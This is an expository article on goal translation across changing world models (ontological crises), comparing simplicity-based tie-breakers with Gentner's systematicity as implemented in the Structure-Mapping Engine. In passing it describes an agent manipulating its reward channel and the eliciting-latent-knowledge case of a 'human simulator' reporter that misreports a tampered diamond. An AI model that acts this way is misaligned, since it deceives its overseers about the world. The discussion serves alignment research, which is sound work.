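# Structure-mapping theory of analogy and systematicity as a way to choose between translations of a goal

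## Carrying a goal from one model of the world to another

Psychologists who study analogy and researchers who design artificial agents both have to match the items in one description to the items in another that is built from different objects and relations. In the comparison of the atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets, and these matches determine what the comparison means. When an agent replaces its description of its surroundings with a better one, the matches between the old and new descriptions determine what it will then try to bring about.

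An agent is a person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. It predicts the effects of its actions using a world model, or ontology, made up of the objects, states and relations it uses to describe the world. A common way to state its goal is a utility function U, which assigns each state in the model a number for how good that state is. A heating controller might have a model whose only states are room temperatures and a utility function that is highest at 20 degrees.

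A utility function of this kind depends on the model it was written for. Designers can write one by hand only for a model they understand, but *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that increasingly complex agents will need to learn their world models rather than be given them. A learned model may contain nothing that the utility function refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot evaluate outcomes, and so cannot plan, until it has some translation of its goal.

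*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with a machine meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Suppose its programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. Their model represents every carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, and their utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type. Later the machine adopts a model of nuclei and electrons, which contains no type-6 objects. The article calls this the utility rebinding problem. Common sense suggests counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon, but the article has no formula that would produce that answer. Common sense also leaves open whether diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the programmers had no vocabulary in which to decide the question.

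Keeping the old utility function does not avoid the decision. If the function assigns the same value to every state without type-6 objects, all outcomes in the new model are equally good and the goal no longer guides action there. An agent that still assigns a small probability to the old physics would then act only for the sake of that possibility.

One way to avoid translating the goal is to state it in terms of sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and maximises the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc objects that a reward signal only stands in for the changes in the outside world that the designers want, and that the agent may come to manipulate whatever produces the signal. Designers who want actual diamonds, rather than a camera that shows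 diamonds, still need to translate the goal.

### Translation maps and prediction matching

A translation map is a correspondence between two world models that lets a goal stated in one apply in the other. Write it as a function f that takes each state x of the new model to a state f(x) of the old one. The translated utility function is then

U'(x) = U(f(x)).

To evaluate a state in the new model, the agent finds the corresponding state in the old model and uses its value under the original goal. The map runs from new states to old ones because every new state needs a value, and the original goal is defined only on old states.

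Translating from a more detailed model to a less detailed one is often easier than the reverse. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example in which a person's model records the location of a diamond as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while an AI's model records what occupies each point in space. A simple procedure can search the points for the diamond and pick the description that covers its location, but no procedure could recover the exact point from "out of the country".

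The example also shows a drawback. Many new states can share one old state, and U' then gives them all the same value regardless of how they differ. When the correspondence is uncertain, f(x) can be a probability distribution over old states, as it is for de Blanc, and U'(x) becomes the average of U over that distribution. If x corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10 and with probability 0.3 to one worth nothing, then x is worth 7.

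The formula accepts any f whatever, including absurd ones, so f has to pass some test. Prediction matching is the requirement that a translation map make the two models' predictions agree. Let R₁(x) stand for the sensor readings that the new model predicts in state x, and R₀(y) for those that the old model predicts in state y. Let T₁(x, a) and T₀(y, a) be the states that each model predicts will follow an action a. A map that matches predictions perfectly satisfies

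R₀(f(x)) = R₁(x) and f(T₁(x, a)) = T₀(f(x), a)

for every new state x and every action a. A new state and its old counterpart should lead to the same readings, and it should make no difference whether one predicts first and translates afterwards or translates first and then predicts. Perfect agreement is rare, since an agent usually replaces a model because the old one predicted something wrongly. In practice one looks for the maps that come closest, which is what de Blanc's search procedure does.

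Several maps can come equally close. Suppose the old model has a symmetry g, a rearrangement of its states that changes none of its predictions. If f passes the test, then f followed by g passes it too, because g replaces each old state with one that gives the same predictions. The two translated goals are U(f(x)) and U(g(f(x))), and they differ unless U assigns the same value to each state and its replacement.

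Symmetry is only one source of the trouble. Two models can make identical testable predictions and have radically different internal structures, a point that the philosopher W. V. Quine made well known. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this point in *Natural Latents* and prove when translation is safe. Their theorem concerns two models that make the same predictions about a pair of observable quantities, where each model's hidden variables account for all of the dependence between the two observables. A hidden variable of one model is then guaranteed to be a function of the other model's hidden variables if and only if each observable alone is enough to determine that variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition because it can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, but the thing a goal is about may not meet it.

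Christiano and colleagues give a case where the ambiguity would do harm. An AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Its developers train an additional component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using only situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The reporter could be a direct translator, which reads the diamond's position from the AI's model, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers throughout training, but if a thief tampers with the camera so skilfully that no person could notice, only the direct translator answers correctly.

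*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related limit. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The paper also leaves open what an honest answer would mean when a question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's world model. In that case no suitable map exists, so a method of choosing among maps will not help.

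### Choosing among maps that predict equally well

A tie-breaker is a criterion for choosing among translation maps that match predictions equally well. A common choice is simplicity, measured by description length, which is the number of bits needed to state something in a given code or programming language. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001 throughout, which a one-line program can print. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the sequence itself, because the sequence has no regularity to exploit.

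The same measure can rank hypotheses. In its simplest version, the minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number that describe the data D with the hypothesis's help. When H assigns probabilities, L(D|H) equals −log P(D|H), so a hypothesis that made the data probable leaves little more to describe. The cost L(H) protects against overfitting. A polynomial with enough coefficients will pass exactly through any set of points and then typically miss the next ones badly, and each extra coefficient adds to L(H).

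Let D be the agent's sensor readings, and hold both world models fixed. Translation maps that match predictions equally well then have the same L(D|H), so their sums differ only in the length of the map, and the principle selects the shortest. A short map is attractive because it has less room for contrivance. A map that lists a separate entry for every state could be contrived to fit all past readings, and would give no reason to trust its next entry.

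How short a map is, however, depends on the code. For general-purpose programming languages, the invariance theorem limits this dependence: the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in two languages differ by at most a constant, however long the data. Grünwald warns that the theorem helps little with small samples, where arbitrary details of syntax may determine which hypothesis is shortest. It therefore helps least with very short descriptions, such as a map between two small models. Work on neural networks still leaves the designer free to choose the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the designer of such a two-part code may choose any prior over a network's weights, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the precision of the encoded weights affects the balance between the two terms. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*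 raises a similar worry about rules linking an agent's experiences to physical states, since a designer might penalise complexity in those rules too heavily or too lightly compared with complexity in the physics.

Choosing the shortest map can select the human simulator over the direct translator in the diamond case, even though the simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning and the translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's length can grow with the AI's model until the simulator is shorter. If the AI's model represents a room in terms of fields, for example, the translator may have to build up atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can count the people present. They concede that this example is not very realistic, but they see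 the same risk in existing neural networks, whose internal workings are already complicated.

A rival criterion comes from the psychology of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed that people interpreting an analogy prefer to carry over relations that belong to one interconnected system, a preference Gentner called systematicity. As a tie-breaker, systematicity would favour the translation map whose matched relations are connected by higher-order relations, which are relations between statements, such as one fact causing another.

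### The two-tank example

The following example, invented for this text, has only two maps to choose between. Its materials come from the comparison between water flow and heat flow that Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner used to demonstrate a computer model of analogy in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (1986). Gentner and Forbus (2025) still use this comparison.

An agent looks after an installation that it cannot see. In its old world model, the installation is a pair of water tanks joined by a pipe. Tank u is fuller than tank v, and the difference causes water to flow from u to v. Tank u is also larger and older than v and stands to its left. The agent's goal is to keep u full. Its designers then give it a better model, which replaces the tanks and water with a hot body p and a cold body q. The difference in temperature causes heat to flow from p to q. The cold body q is larger and older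 than p and stands to its left.

In the notation of structure-mapping theory, GREATER(u,v) means u has the higher level or, for bodies, the higher temperature. FLOW(u,v) means something flows from u to v, and CAUSE links the two statements. Map A pairs u with p and v with q. Map B pairs u with q and v with p.

| Old model | New model | Preserved by Map A | Preserved by Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER(u,v) | GREATER(p,q) | yes | no |
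| FLOW(u,v) | FLOW(p,q) | yes | no |
| CAUSE[GREATER(u,v), FLOW(u,v)] | CAUSE[GREATER(p,q), FLOW(p,q)] | yes | no |
| LARGER(u,v) | LARGER(q,p) | no | yes |
| LEFT-OF(u,v) | LEFT-OF(q,p) | no | yes |
| OLDER(u,v) | OLDER(q,p) | no | yes |

Each map preserves three statements and gives up three, so a simple count does not separate them, and neither does prediction matching. The agent has never acted on the installation and has only watched a sensor that shows whether anything is flowing, but not in which direction. A state of the old model is a pair of water levels, for u and v in that order, and a state of the new model is a pair of temperatures, for p and q, all on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that in both models something flows as long as the two numbers differ, and that the flow moves them towards each other at equal speed until they meet. When p is at 9 and q at 3, Map A gives the old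 state (9, 3) and Map B gives (3, 9). The old model predicts flow for the same length of time from both states, and then none. The same holds for every other state, because Map B is Map A followed by an exchange of the two tanks, and that exchange does not change what the old model predicts for the sensor.

If the agent adopts Map A, it must conclude that its old model was wrong about which tank was larger, which was older and which was on the left. If it adopts Map B, it must conclude that the model was wrong about which tank was fuller and which way the water ran. No reading in its records contradicts either conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell's condition fails here for the same reason, since a reading that shows only whether the levels differ cannot determine the level of u.

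The two maps translate the goal differently, though. U is the level of u, the first number in an old state, so the new state with p at 9 and q at 3 is worth 9 under Map A and 3 under Map B. "Keep u full" becomes "keep p hot" under Map A and "keep q hot" under Map B. Each map preserves three statements, but these are connected only in Map A, where CAUSE joins the other two.

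## How structure-mapping theory aligns two domains

The two-tank example began with two finished maps. Structure-mapping theory explains how people find such maps from only a description of each domain. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a computer program that implements the theory. Researchers call the domain an analogy draws on the base and the domain it explains the target. In the two-tank example, the old model is the base and the new model is the target.

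### Objects, attributes and relations

Gentner assumes that people represent a domain as a system of objects, attributes and relations. An object is anything a person treats as a whole at a given level of description, such as a rabbit, a rabbit's ear or a herd of rabbits. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as YELLOW(sun). A relation is a statement that links two or more things, such as ATTRACTS(sun, planet). The items in brackets are the statement's arguments.

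Relations also have an order. COLLIDE(x, y) and STRIKE(y, z) are first-order relations because their arguments are objects. CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] is a second-order relation because its arguments are first-order relations. The order of a relation is one more than that of its highest-order argument, so an explanation with many layers contains high-order relations.

Logic alone is not enough to distinguish attributes from relations. LARGE(star) is short for a comparison with a typical star, and a logician could rewrite any relation as a statement about a single thing. Gentner counts a comparison as a relation only if both things belong to the domain being described. In the solar system, LARGER-THAN(sun, planet) is a relation, whereas a comparison between the sun and a typical star is an attribute of the sun. A description of a domain should reflect how a person thinks about it,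 which may differ between people.

An analogy pairs objects b₁, b₂, ... in the base with objects t₁, t₂, ... in the target. Gentner gives three rules for what else to carry over:

1. Discard attributes. YELLOW(sun) does not become YELLOW(nucleus).
2. Try to preserve relations, so that R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
3. To decide which relations to preserve, choose systems of relations, in which a higher-order relation such as CAUSE links the others and can itself carry over.

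Systematicity, the last of the three rules, is the only one that can distinguish the two maps in the two-tank example. Discarding attributes does not remove LARGER(u,v), LEFT-OF(u,v) or OLDER(u,v), because each links two objects and is therefore a relation, like GREATER(u,v) and FLOW(u,v).

Gentner proposed these rules because counting shared features gives the wrong results for analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but this does not strengthen the analogy, and a difference in shape would not weaken it. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. All that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

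Gentner also claims that the rules use only the syntax of the descriptions, which means the number of arguments each statement has and how statements nest inside one another. The subject matter plays no part. Consider the analogy "heat is like water", used to explain how a warm house loses heat in cold weather. Water corresponds to heat, a vessel to the house and the vessel's lid to the roof. Suppose that the listener knows two things about water:

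- AND[CONTAIN(vessel, water), ON-TOP-OF(lid, vessel)]
- CAUSE{AND[PUNCTURE(vessel), CONTAIN(vessel, water)], FLOW-FROM(water, vessel)}

The fact about the puncture is the useful one because it suggests that heat escapes through gaps in the house. A rule that selected only causal knowledge would include it, but would exclude analogies based on spatial or mathematical relations. A rule that selected "appropriate" knowledge would be too vague. Systematicity selects the puncture because the statements describing it are more deeply nested. Gentner's argument assumes that people usually represent causal knowledge in deeper structures than static facts. Where that assumption fails, systematicity provides no other way to identify causes.

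The rules require a way to tell when two relations are the same. Gentner (1983) assumes that a relation in one domain maps to an identical relation in the other. If the relations only had to be similar, one would need to define their similarity by the similarity of their components, then define that in turn, and so on without end.

### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system, which Rutherford's model made familiar. MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet) carries over to the nucleus and the electron, while HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet) does not. The two relations have the same form and link the same objects, so whether each carries over must depend on what else it is connected to.

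The sun's greater mass belongs to a group of facts that depend on one another. The others are the distance between the sun and the planet, the attraction between them, and the planet's motion around the sun. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around the planet. Gentner expresses these dependencies as equations:

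F = G mₛ mₚ / R² = mₛ aₛ = mₚ aₚ

Here F is the gravitational force, G is a constant and R is the distance, while m and a are the mass and acceleration of the sun (s) and the planet (p). The same force acts on both bodies, so the less massive one accelerates more. In the atom, the force comes from the electric charges q of the nucleus (n) and the electron (e). With k as the electrical constant, the size of the force satisfies

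F = k qₙ qₑ / R² = mₙ aₙ = mₑ aₑ.

Charge replaces mass in the formula for the force, but mass still determines which body moves more. MORE-MASSIVE-THAN therefore belongs to a system that exists in both domains. Temperature appears in neither set of equations, so HOTTER-THAN is not mapped. People do not need to know the equations to choose which relation to map. Gentner assumes that a rough sense of how force, mass and motion depend on each other is often enough.

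When Falkenhainer and colleagues gave SME a simplified version of the example, the program built three mappings and ranked the standard one highest. The second-ranked mapping paired the same objects but matched the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass. It scored lower mainly because no other relation that could carry over depended on temperature. Giving SME many more facts about the sun's heat would not have changed this, because the atom's description had no matching system. If the target had been a home heating system, temperature would have been the relation to keep. The relevant system of relations therefore depends on both domains.

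Gentner uses the same distinctions to separate analogy from other comparisons:

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | few | many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | many | few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | few | few | Coffee is like the solar system |

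Analogy and literal similarity are the ends of a continuum, and the more attributes the objects share, the closer a comparison is to literal similarity. Gentner suggests that literal similarities are easy to notice but of little use for finding causal principles, because so much matches that no one can tell what is essential. Analogies are harder to notice, but they have fewer matches to sort through. Mere-appearance matches can be appealing but explain very little.

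### How SME builds a mapping

SME's standard example compares two simple arrangements. In the base, a pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial. In the target, a metal bar joins warm coffee to an ice cube. Falkenhainer and colleagues gave the program these descriptions:

| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)] | GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)] |
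| GREATER[DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)] | |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE[the pressure difference, the flow] | |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

PRESSURE, DIAMETER and TEMPERATURE are functions. PRESSURE(beaker) is a quantity, so unlike an attribute or a relation, it cannot be true or false. The target has no CAUSE statement because the learner does not yet know why heat flows.

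Gentner and Forbus (2025) divide SME's work into three phases. In the first, SME pairs every statement in the base with every statement in the target that has the same relation or attribute, and then pairs their arguments. Each pair is a match hypothesis, and at this point the hypotheses may contradict one another. The water and heat descriptions produce 14 match hypotheses. The temperature difference matches both the pressure difference and the diameter difference. Water matches heat because they have the same role in FLOW, but it also matches coffee because both are liquids with flat tops. CAUSE has no match. SME never pairs the beaker with heat, because they are not corresponding arguments in any two matched statements.

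Requiring relations to be identical rules out many possible matches before systematicity has any effect. Falkenhainer and colleagues also ran the example with rules that let almost any statement match any other, and SME then produced 74 match hypotheses and 26 complete mappings, four of which tied for the highest score. It therefore matters who chose the relation labels, and in early work this was usually the researcher.

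In the second phase, SME enforces structural consistency, which has two parts. The one-to-one constraint allows each item at most one partner. Parallel connectivity requires that when two statements match, the arguments in corresponding positions also match. Gentner and Forbus illustrate both with "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky". If the two acts of chasing match, parallel connectivity pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. Under the one-to-one constraint, Fluffy in the first sentence then cannot also match Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal.

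SME discards any match hypothesis that cannot meet these constraints and records which of the others cannot appear together. It then forms clusters called kernels. As Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, in *The SME algorithm, version 4*, define it, a kernel consists of a consistent match that is not itself an argument of a larger match, together with all the matches beneath it. Applied to this example, the definition gives five kernels:

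| Matched statements | Object pairs that the match requires |
|---|---|
| Pressure difference with temperature difference | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube |
| Diameter difference with temperature difference | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube |
| Flow of water with flow of heat | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar |
| LIQUID(water) with LIQUID(coffee) | water–coffee |
| FLAT-TOP(water) with FLAT-TOP(coffee) | water–coffee |

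The pressure and diameter kernels cannot both belong to one mapping, because both match to the same temperature difference. The two kernels based on how the liquids look pair coffee with water, so they conflict with every kernel that pairs coffee with the beaker.

In the third phase, SME merges kernels into complete mappings. Each kernel has a structural score, which rises with the size and depth of the structure it matches. The program starts with the highest-scoring kernel and goes down the list, adding each kernel that is consistent with those already accepted. This is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best available option at each step and does not reconsider earlier choices.

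Before this general merge, SME combines kernels whose base statements belong to the same larger statement. In the water description, CAUSE connects the pressure difference to the flow, so SME merges the pressure and flow kernels. The diameter kernel could have joined the flow kernel instead, since the two are also consistent. CAUSE therefore affects the outcome even though it has no partner in the target. The resulting mapping pairs the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, water with heat, the pipe with the bar, and pressure with temperature.

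SME can then build alternative mappings from the remaining kernels. By default it returns at most three mappings and drops any that score more than 20 per cent below the best.

The two-tank example produces four kernels. Map A is the kernel that matches CAUSE to CAUSE, with GREATER and FLOW beneath it. LARGER, LEFT-OF and OLDER each form a separate kernel, and these three merge into Map B. Matching and merging thus produce the same two maps, and the score determines which one is chosen.

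### Candidate inferences

A mapping can also add to what a person knows about the target. A candidate inference is a statement that is true of the base and that the alignment suggests may be true of the target. To produce one, SME looks for a base statement that has no partner but is connected to material that does. It copies the statement and replaces each part that has a partner with that partner. In the water example, this gives

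CAUSE{GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)], FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)},

which means that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

Versions of SME differ in how closely an inference must be connected to the mapping. The 1989 version could copy a statement only if it contained other statements already in the mapping. It could not infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube, because the diameter difference in the base has no link to pressure or flow. By default, version 4 requires only a shared object, so the diameter statement qualifies because it mentions the beaker and the vial. Forbus and colleagues accept this because another process has to check every inference anyway, and they provide a switch that restores the stricter rule. Gentner and Forbus describe the stricter rule, under which an inference must belong to the common system.

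Sometimes an object in the base statement has no partner. Suppose the heat description did not include FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar). Then nothing would match the water or the pipe. SME would still copy the flow statement, but with placeholders for something like water and something like a pipe. If the same unmatched object appears again in the inference, SME uses the same placeholder.

Scientists have made conjectures of this kind. In *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) give the example of caloric, a heat-carrying fluid that scientists conjectured from the analogy between heat and water. Falkenhainer and colleagues mention the ether, which physicists proposed as a medium for light because other waves need one. Physicists later abandoned both ideas, so a conjectured object can follow from a good alignment and still not exist.

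Falkenhainer and colleagues also describe PHINEAS, a learning program that used SME to build a whole theory out of candidate inferences. PHINEAS received measurements of a hot horseshoe in water. The horseshoe's temperature fell and the water's rose until they were equal. The program had no theory of heat, but its memory contained an episode in which water flowed through a pipe from a beaker to a vial until the pressures were equal. SME compared the two histories and paired pressure with temperature, the beaker with the horseshoe, and the vial with the water around the horseshoe. It then used these pairs to carry over the program's theory of liquid flow. In the new theory, heat flows at a rate proportional to the difference in temperature, and the flow reduces the heat of the horseshoe and adds to that of the water. The theory also contained a placeholder for the pipe's counterpart. PHINEAS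 searched its knowledge of paths and inferred that immersion or physical contact probably filled this role.

Comparing the histories resembles prediction matching because it pairs quantities that change in the same way over time. But PHINEAS used the behaviour to fix the correspondences and then structure to extend them, while a tie-breaker has to choose between correspondences that the behaviour leaves open.

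SME checks little of what it infers. The 1989 program rejected an inference that merely reversed the arguments of a known statement, such as GREATER[MASS(planet), MASS(sun)] when the target already contained GREATER[MASS(sun), MASS(planet)]. Any other test of truth or usefulness happens outside the program.

### The cost of finding the best mapping

A description can be drawn as a network in which lines join each statement to its arguments. The best mapping between two descriptions is the largest and deepest structure that their networks share. Gentner and Forbus note that matching networks in this way is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

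The difficulty appears even in a simple case. Suppose both descriptions use only the relation NEIGHBOURS(x, y), and every object in the target is a neighbour of every other. A mapping can match all of the target's statements only if the base contains an equally large group of objects that are all neighbours of each other. Finding such groups in a network is the clique problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

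Strictly speaking, the term NP-complete applies to the yes-or-no question of whether a mapping of at least a given quality exists. Finding the best mapping is at least as hard, and researchers call it NP-hard. van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, cite Veale and Keane (1997) for this result, along with a report of their own. They also count the possible mappings. If each network has n items, the number is

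Σ C(n, k)² · k!, summed over k from 0 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. One chooses k items from each network and can then pair them in k! ways. With 6 items in each network there are 13,327 mappings, and with 18 there are more than the number of seconds since the universe began. The four objects on each side of the water example can already be paired in 209 ways, if one counts pairings that leave some objects out.

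Structural consistency rules out most of these possibilities, but sometimes leaves too many. The 1989 version of SME constructed every consistent mapping of maximum size. In the worst case, its running time grew in proportion to N!, the number of ways to arrange N items in order. This happens, for example, when each description consists of N separate statements that all use the same attribute, so that any statement in one can match any statement in the other.

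Falkenhainer and colleagues suspected that matching was slow when descriptions were flat, with little nesting, or repeated the same relation many times. van Rooij and colleagues tested these suspicions mathematically, because slow runs of one program cannot show that the problem itself is hard. They asked which features of the input must be small for some algorithm to be fast even on large inputs. Keeping the number of objects small is enough, but keeping the descriptions deeply nested is not, and neither is limiting how often a relation appears or how many arguments it takes. Once the objects are matched, parallel connectivity leaves much less freedom in matching the statements about them. This explains why the atom example is easy, with two objects on each side, while a comparison between a composer and a general, with six on each side, took SME longer.

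The result only partly helps an agent that changes its world model, because the number of objects must be small in both the old and new descriptions. In the two-tank example, each model has two objects, so an exhaustive search is trivial. The guarantee doesn't cover a new model that represents millions of atoms, however simple the old model was.

SME now avoids the problem by giving up the guarantee of finding the best mapping. Its running time grows at worst in proportion to n² log n, where n is the number of items in a description. Comparing every base statement with every target statement can produce about n² match hypotheses and therefore about n² kernels. Sorting the kernels by score takes time proportional to n² log n, and the remaining steps take no longer. In practice the program usually takes much less time. Forbus and colleagues measured more than 5,800 comparisons from earlier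 simulations of tasks such as solving physics problems and making moral decisions. The descriptions averaged between 16 and 89 relations, depending on the task, and the largest had 298. Well-connected descriptions tend to produce a few large kernels, so adding structure can make matching faster.

The greedy merge can miss the highest-scoring mapping. Suppose a kernel that scores 10 conflicts with two others that score 7 each, and those two are consistent with each other. The merge starts with the 10 and cannot add either 7, although the two together would score 14. SME still finds the pair in this case, because it builds its next mapping from the remaining kernels. But suppose three kernels score 10, each conflicting with every other kernel, and the two that score 7 come from separate systems in the base. SME then returns the three mappings that score 10 and stops. An agent that used SME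 to choose a translation of its goal could therefore adopt a less systematic mapping than another available one, with no sign that this had happened.

The order in which information arrives can also affect the mapping. SME can extend an existing mapping when either description gains new statements, which suits an agent that is still learning. But if the early information was misleading, the extended mapping may be worse than a fresh one. A separate operation rebuilds the mappings from all the kernels. SME does not start this operation automatically, so another program has to trigger it when it is worth doing, using SME's estimate of how much of the possible structural score the current mappings achieve.

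### Later changes and other models

The 1989 program had separate rule sets for analogy, literal similarity and mere appearance. Its analogy rules ignored attributes unless they formed part of a higher-order structure. Separate rule sets implied that people know what kind of comparison they are making before they make it, which is implausible when someone notices a similarity by chance. SME now tries to match attributes, functions and relations in every comparison, and the result determines the kind of comparison. Gentner's rule of discarding attributes has in effect become an outcome of the matching. In the water example, the shared attribute LIQUID is included at the start but drops out because it would pair coffee with water.

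The requirement of identical matches has also loosened since 1983. The 1989 program already let different functions match, such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE. Forbus and colleagues now treat this as part of a general principle called tiered identicality. Relations must normally be identical, but different functions may align if this supports a larger match. Some tasks also allow different relations to align if a larger structure suggests the match and the relations pass a further test, usually that both are types of the same more general relation. Gentner and Forbus give the example of "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred", which can both count as pursuing. Without some limit, two networks with the same shape could match even if their contents were unrelated.

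Other programs work differently from SME. ACME, which Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard published in 1989, builds a network in which compatible pairings strengthen each other and competing ones weaken each other, so it favors one-to-one matching but doesn't require it. Hummel and Holyoak (1997) designed LISA to be sensitive to structure while tolerating partial matches. It selects a structure in one domain and projects it onto the other, whereas SME aligns the two before projecting anything. Copycat, by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter, solves analogies between strings of letters. It develops its descriptions of the strings while it matches them, but SME starts with finished descriptions. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement that people align similar relations and pair objects by their roles in them. Forbus and colleagues find similarly wide agreement on structural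 consistency, but some of the computer models don't use systematicity.

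## How systematicity is scored

SME ranks mappings by their structural scores, and in the two-tank example only this ranking separates Map A from Map B. SME can compute systematicity from local steps, each involving one match and the matches between its arguments, even though systematicity seems to be a property of a mapping as a whole. Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *Structural Evaluation of Analogies*, explain the method and test it against two alternatives.

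### Trickle-down scoring

Their name for the method is trickle-down. Every match between two relations starts with the same small local score, s. It then adds t times its own score to each match between its arguments, where t is a multiplier that the researcher sets. Those matches do the same for the matches beneath them, and so on down to the objects. No match can score more than 1. For a match m,

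score(m) = min(1, s + t × the sum of the scores of the matches directly above m),

and the structural score of a mapping is the sum of the scores of all its matches.

A match between two CAUSE statements gets the same local score as a match between two LEFT-OF statements, so CAUSE affects the score only through the matches beneath it. Forbus and colleagues argue that if CAUSE had extra weight, they would have to decide whether PREVENT, ENABLE and HAMPER should have it too, and that spatial relations may matter more than causal ones in a task such as navigation.

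For the two-tank example, let the local score be 0.01 for relations and 0 for objects, and let the multiplier be 4.

| Map A | Score | Map B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | 0.01 | LARGER | 0.01 |
| GREATER | 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05 | LEFT-OF | 0.01 |
| FLOW | 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05 | OLDER | 0.01 |
| u with p | 4 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.40 | u with q | 4 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.12 |
| v with q | 0.40 | v with p | 0.12 |
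| **Total** | **0.91** | **Total** | **0.27** |

Both maps match three statements, but Map A scores more than three times as much. Without CAUSE, Map A would consist of two separate relations and score only 0.18, less than Map B. CAUSE adds 0.73, of which 0.01 is its own score, 0.08 is the increase in the scores of GREATER and FLOW, and 0.64 is the increase in the scores of the object pairs. The score grows so quickly because each match passes the full multiplied score to each of its arguments, rather than dividing it among them.

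As long as no match reaches the cap of 1, Map A scores s(3 + 6t + 4t²) and Map B scores s(3 + 6t). The difference, 4t²s, comes entirely from CAUSE, so Map A scores higher for any positive multiplier. If the multiplier is 0, the maps tie, as they did under a simple count of the statements each one preserves.

Map B could still beat Map A if the two models shared enough unconnected facts that favoured it. Each isolated relation between the two objects adds 0.01 for itself and 0.04 for each of the two object pairs, or 0.09 in all. Ten such relations would score 0.90 and eleven would score 0.99, so Map B needs eleven to win. It already has three, so eight more would be enough. These could be relations such as which tank is heavier, rustier or closer to the door, if the old model included them and the new model had the same relations in the opposite direction.

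These totals are useful only for ranking mappings. Forbus and Gentner base their conclusions on which of two scores is higher, never on by how much, to avoid assumptions about the scale of human judgements. The totals do not mean that Map A is three times as likely to be correct as Map B. The size of the gap does affect which mappings SME reports. Map B falls well below the program's default cut-off, so SME would return only Map A.

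### Surface matches and the 1989 sensitivity study

Forbus and Gentner call it swamping when many small matches about appearances outweigh a connected system of relations. They expect swamping to be common because people can see far more than they can explain. Someone looking at a machine may know one or two causal facts about it but dozens about the colour, size and position of its parts. Their Specificity Conjecture is that descriptions dominated by such surface information are very common in human memory, and perhaps outnumber those dominated by abstract relations. They admit there is very little direct evidence about this. But researchers who write descriptions by hand tend to leave out whatever seems irrelevant, so a scoring method that works on those sparse descriptions may fail on fuller ones.

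The test materials were triads of stories from an earlier simulation by Skorstad, Falkenhainer and Gentner (1987), in *Analogical Processing*. Each triad had a base story, a true analogy and a surface match. In the base story of one triad, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. Karla offers him some feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the true analogy, a country sells computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. In the surface match, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her with a bolt fitted with them.

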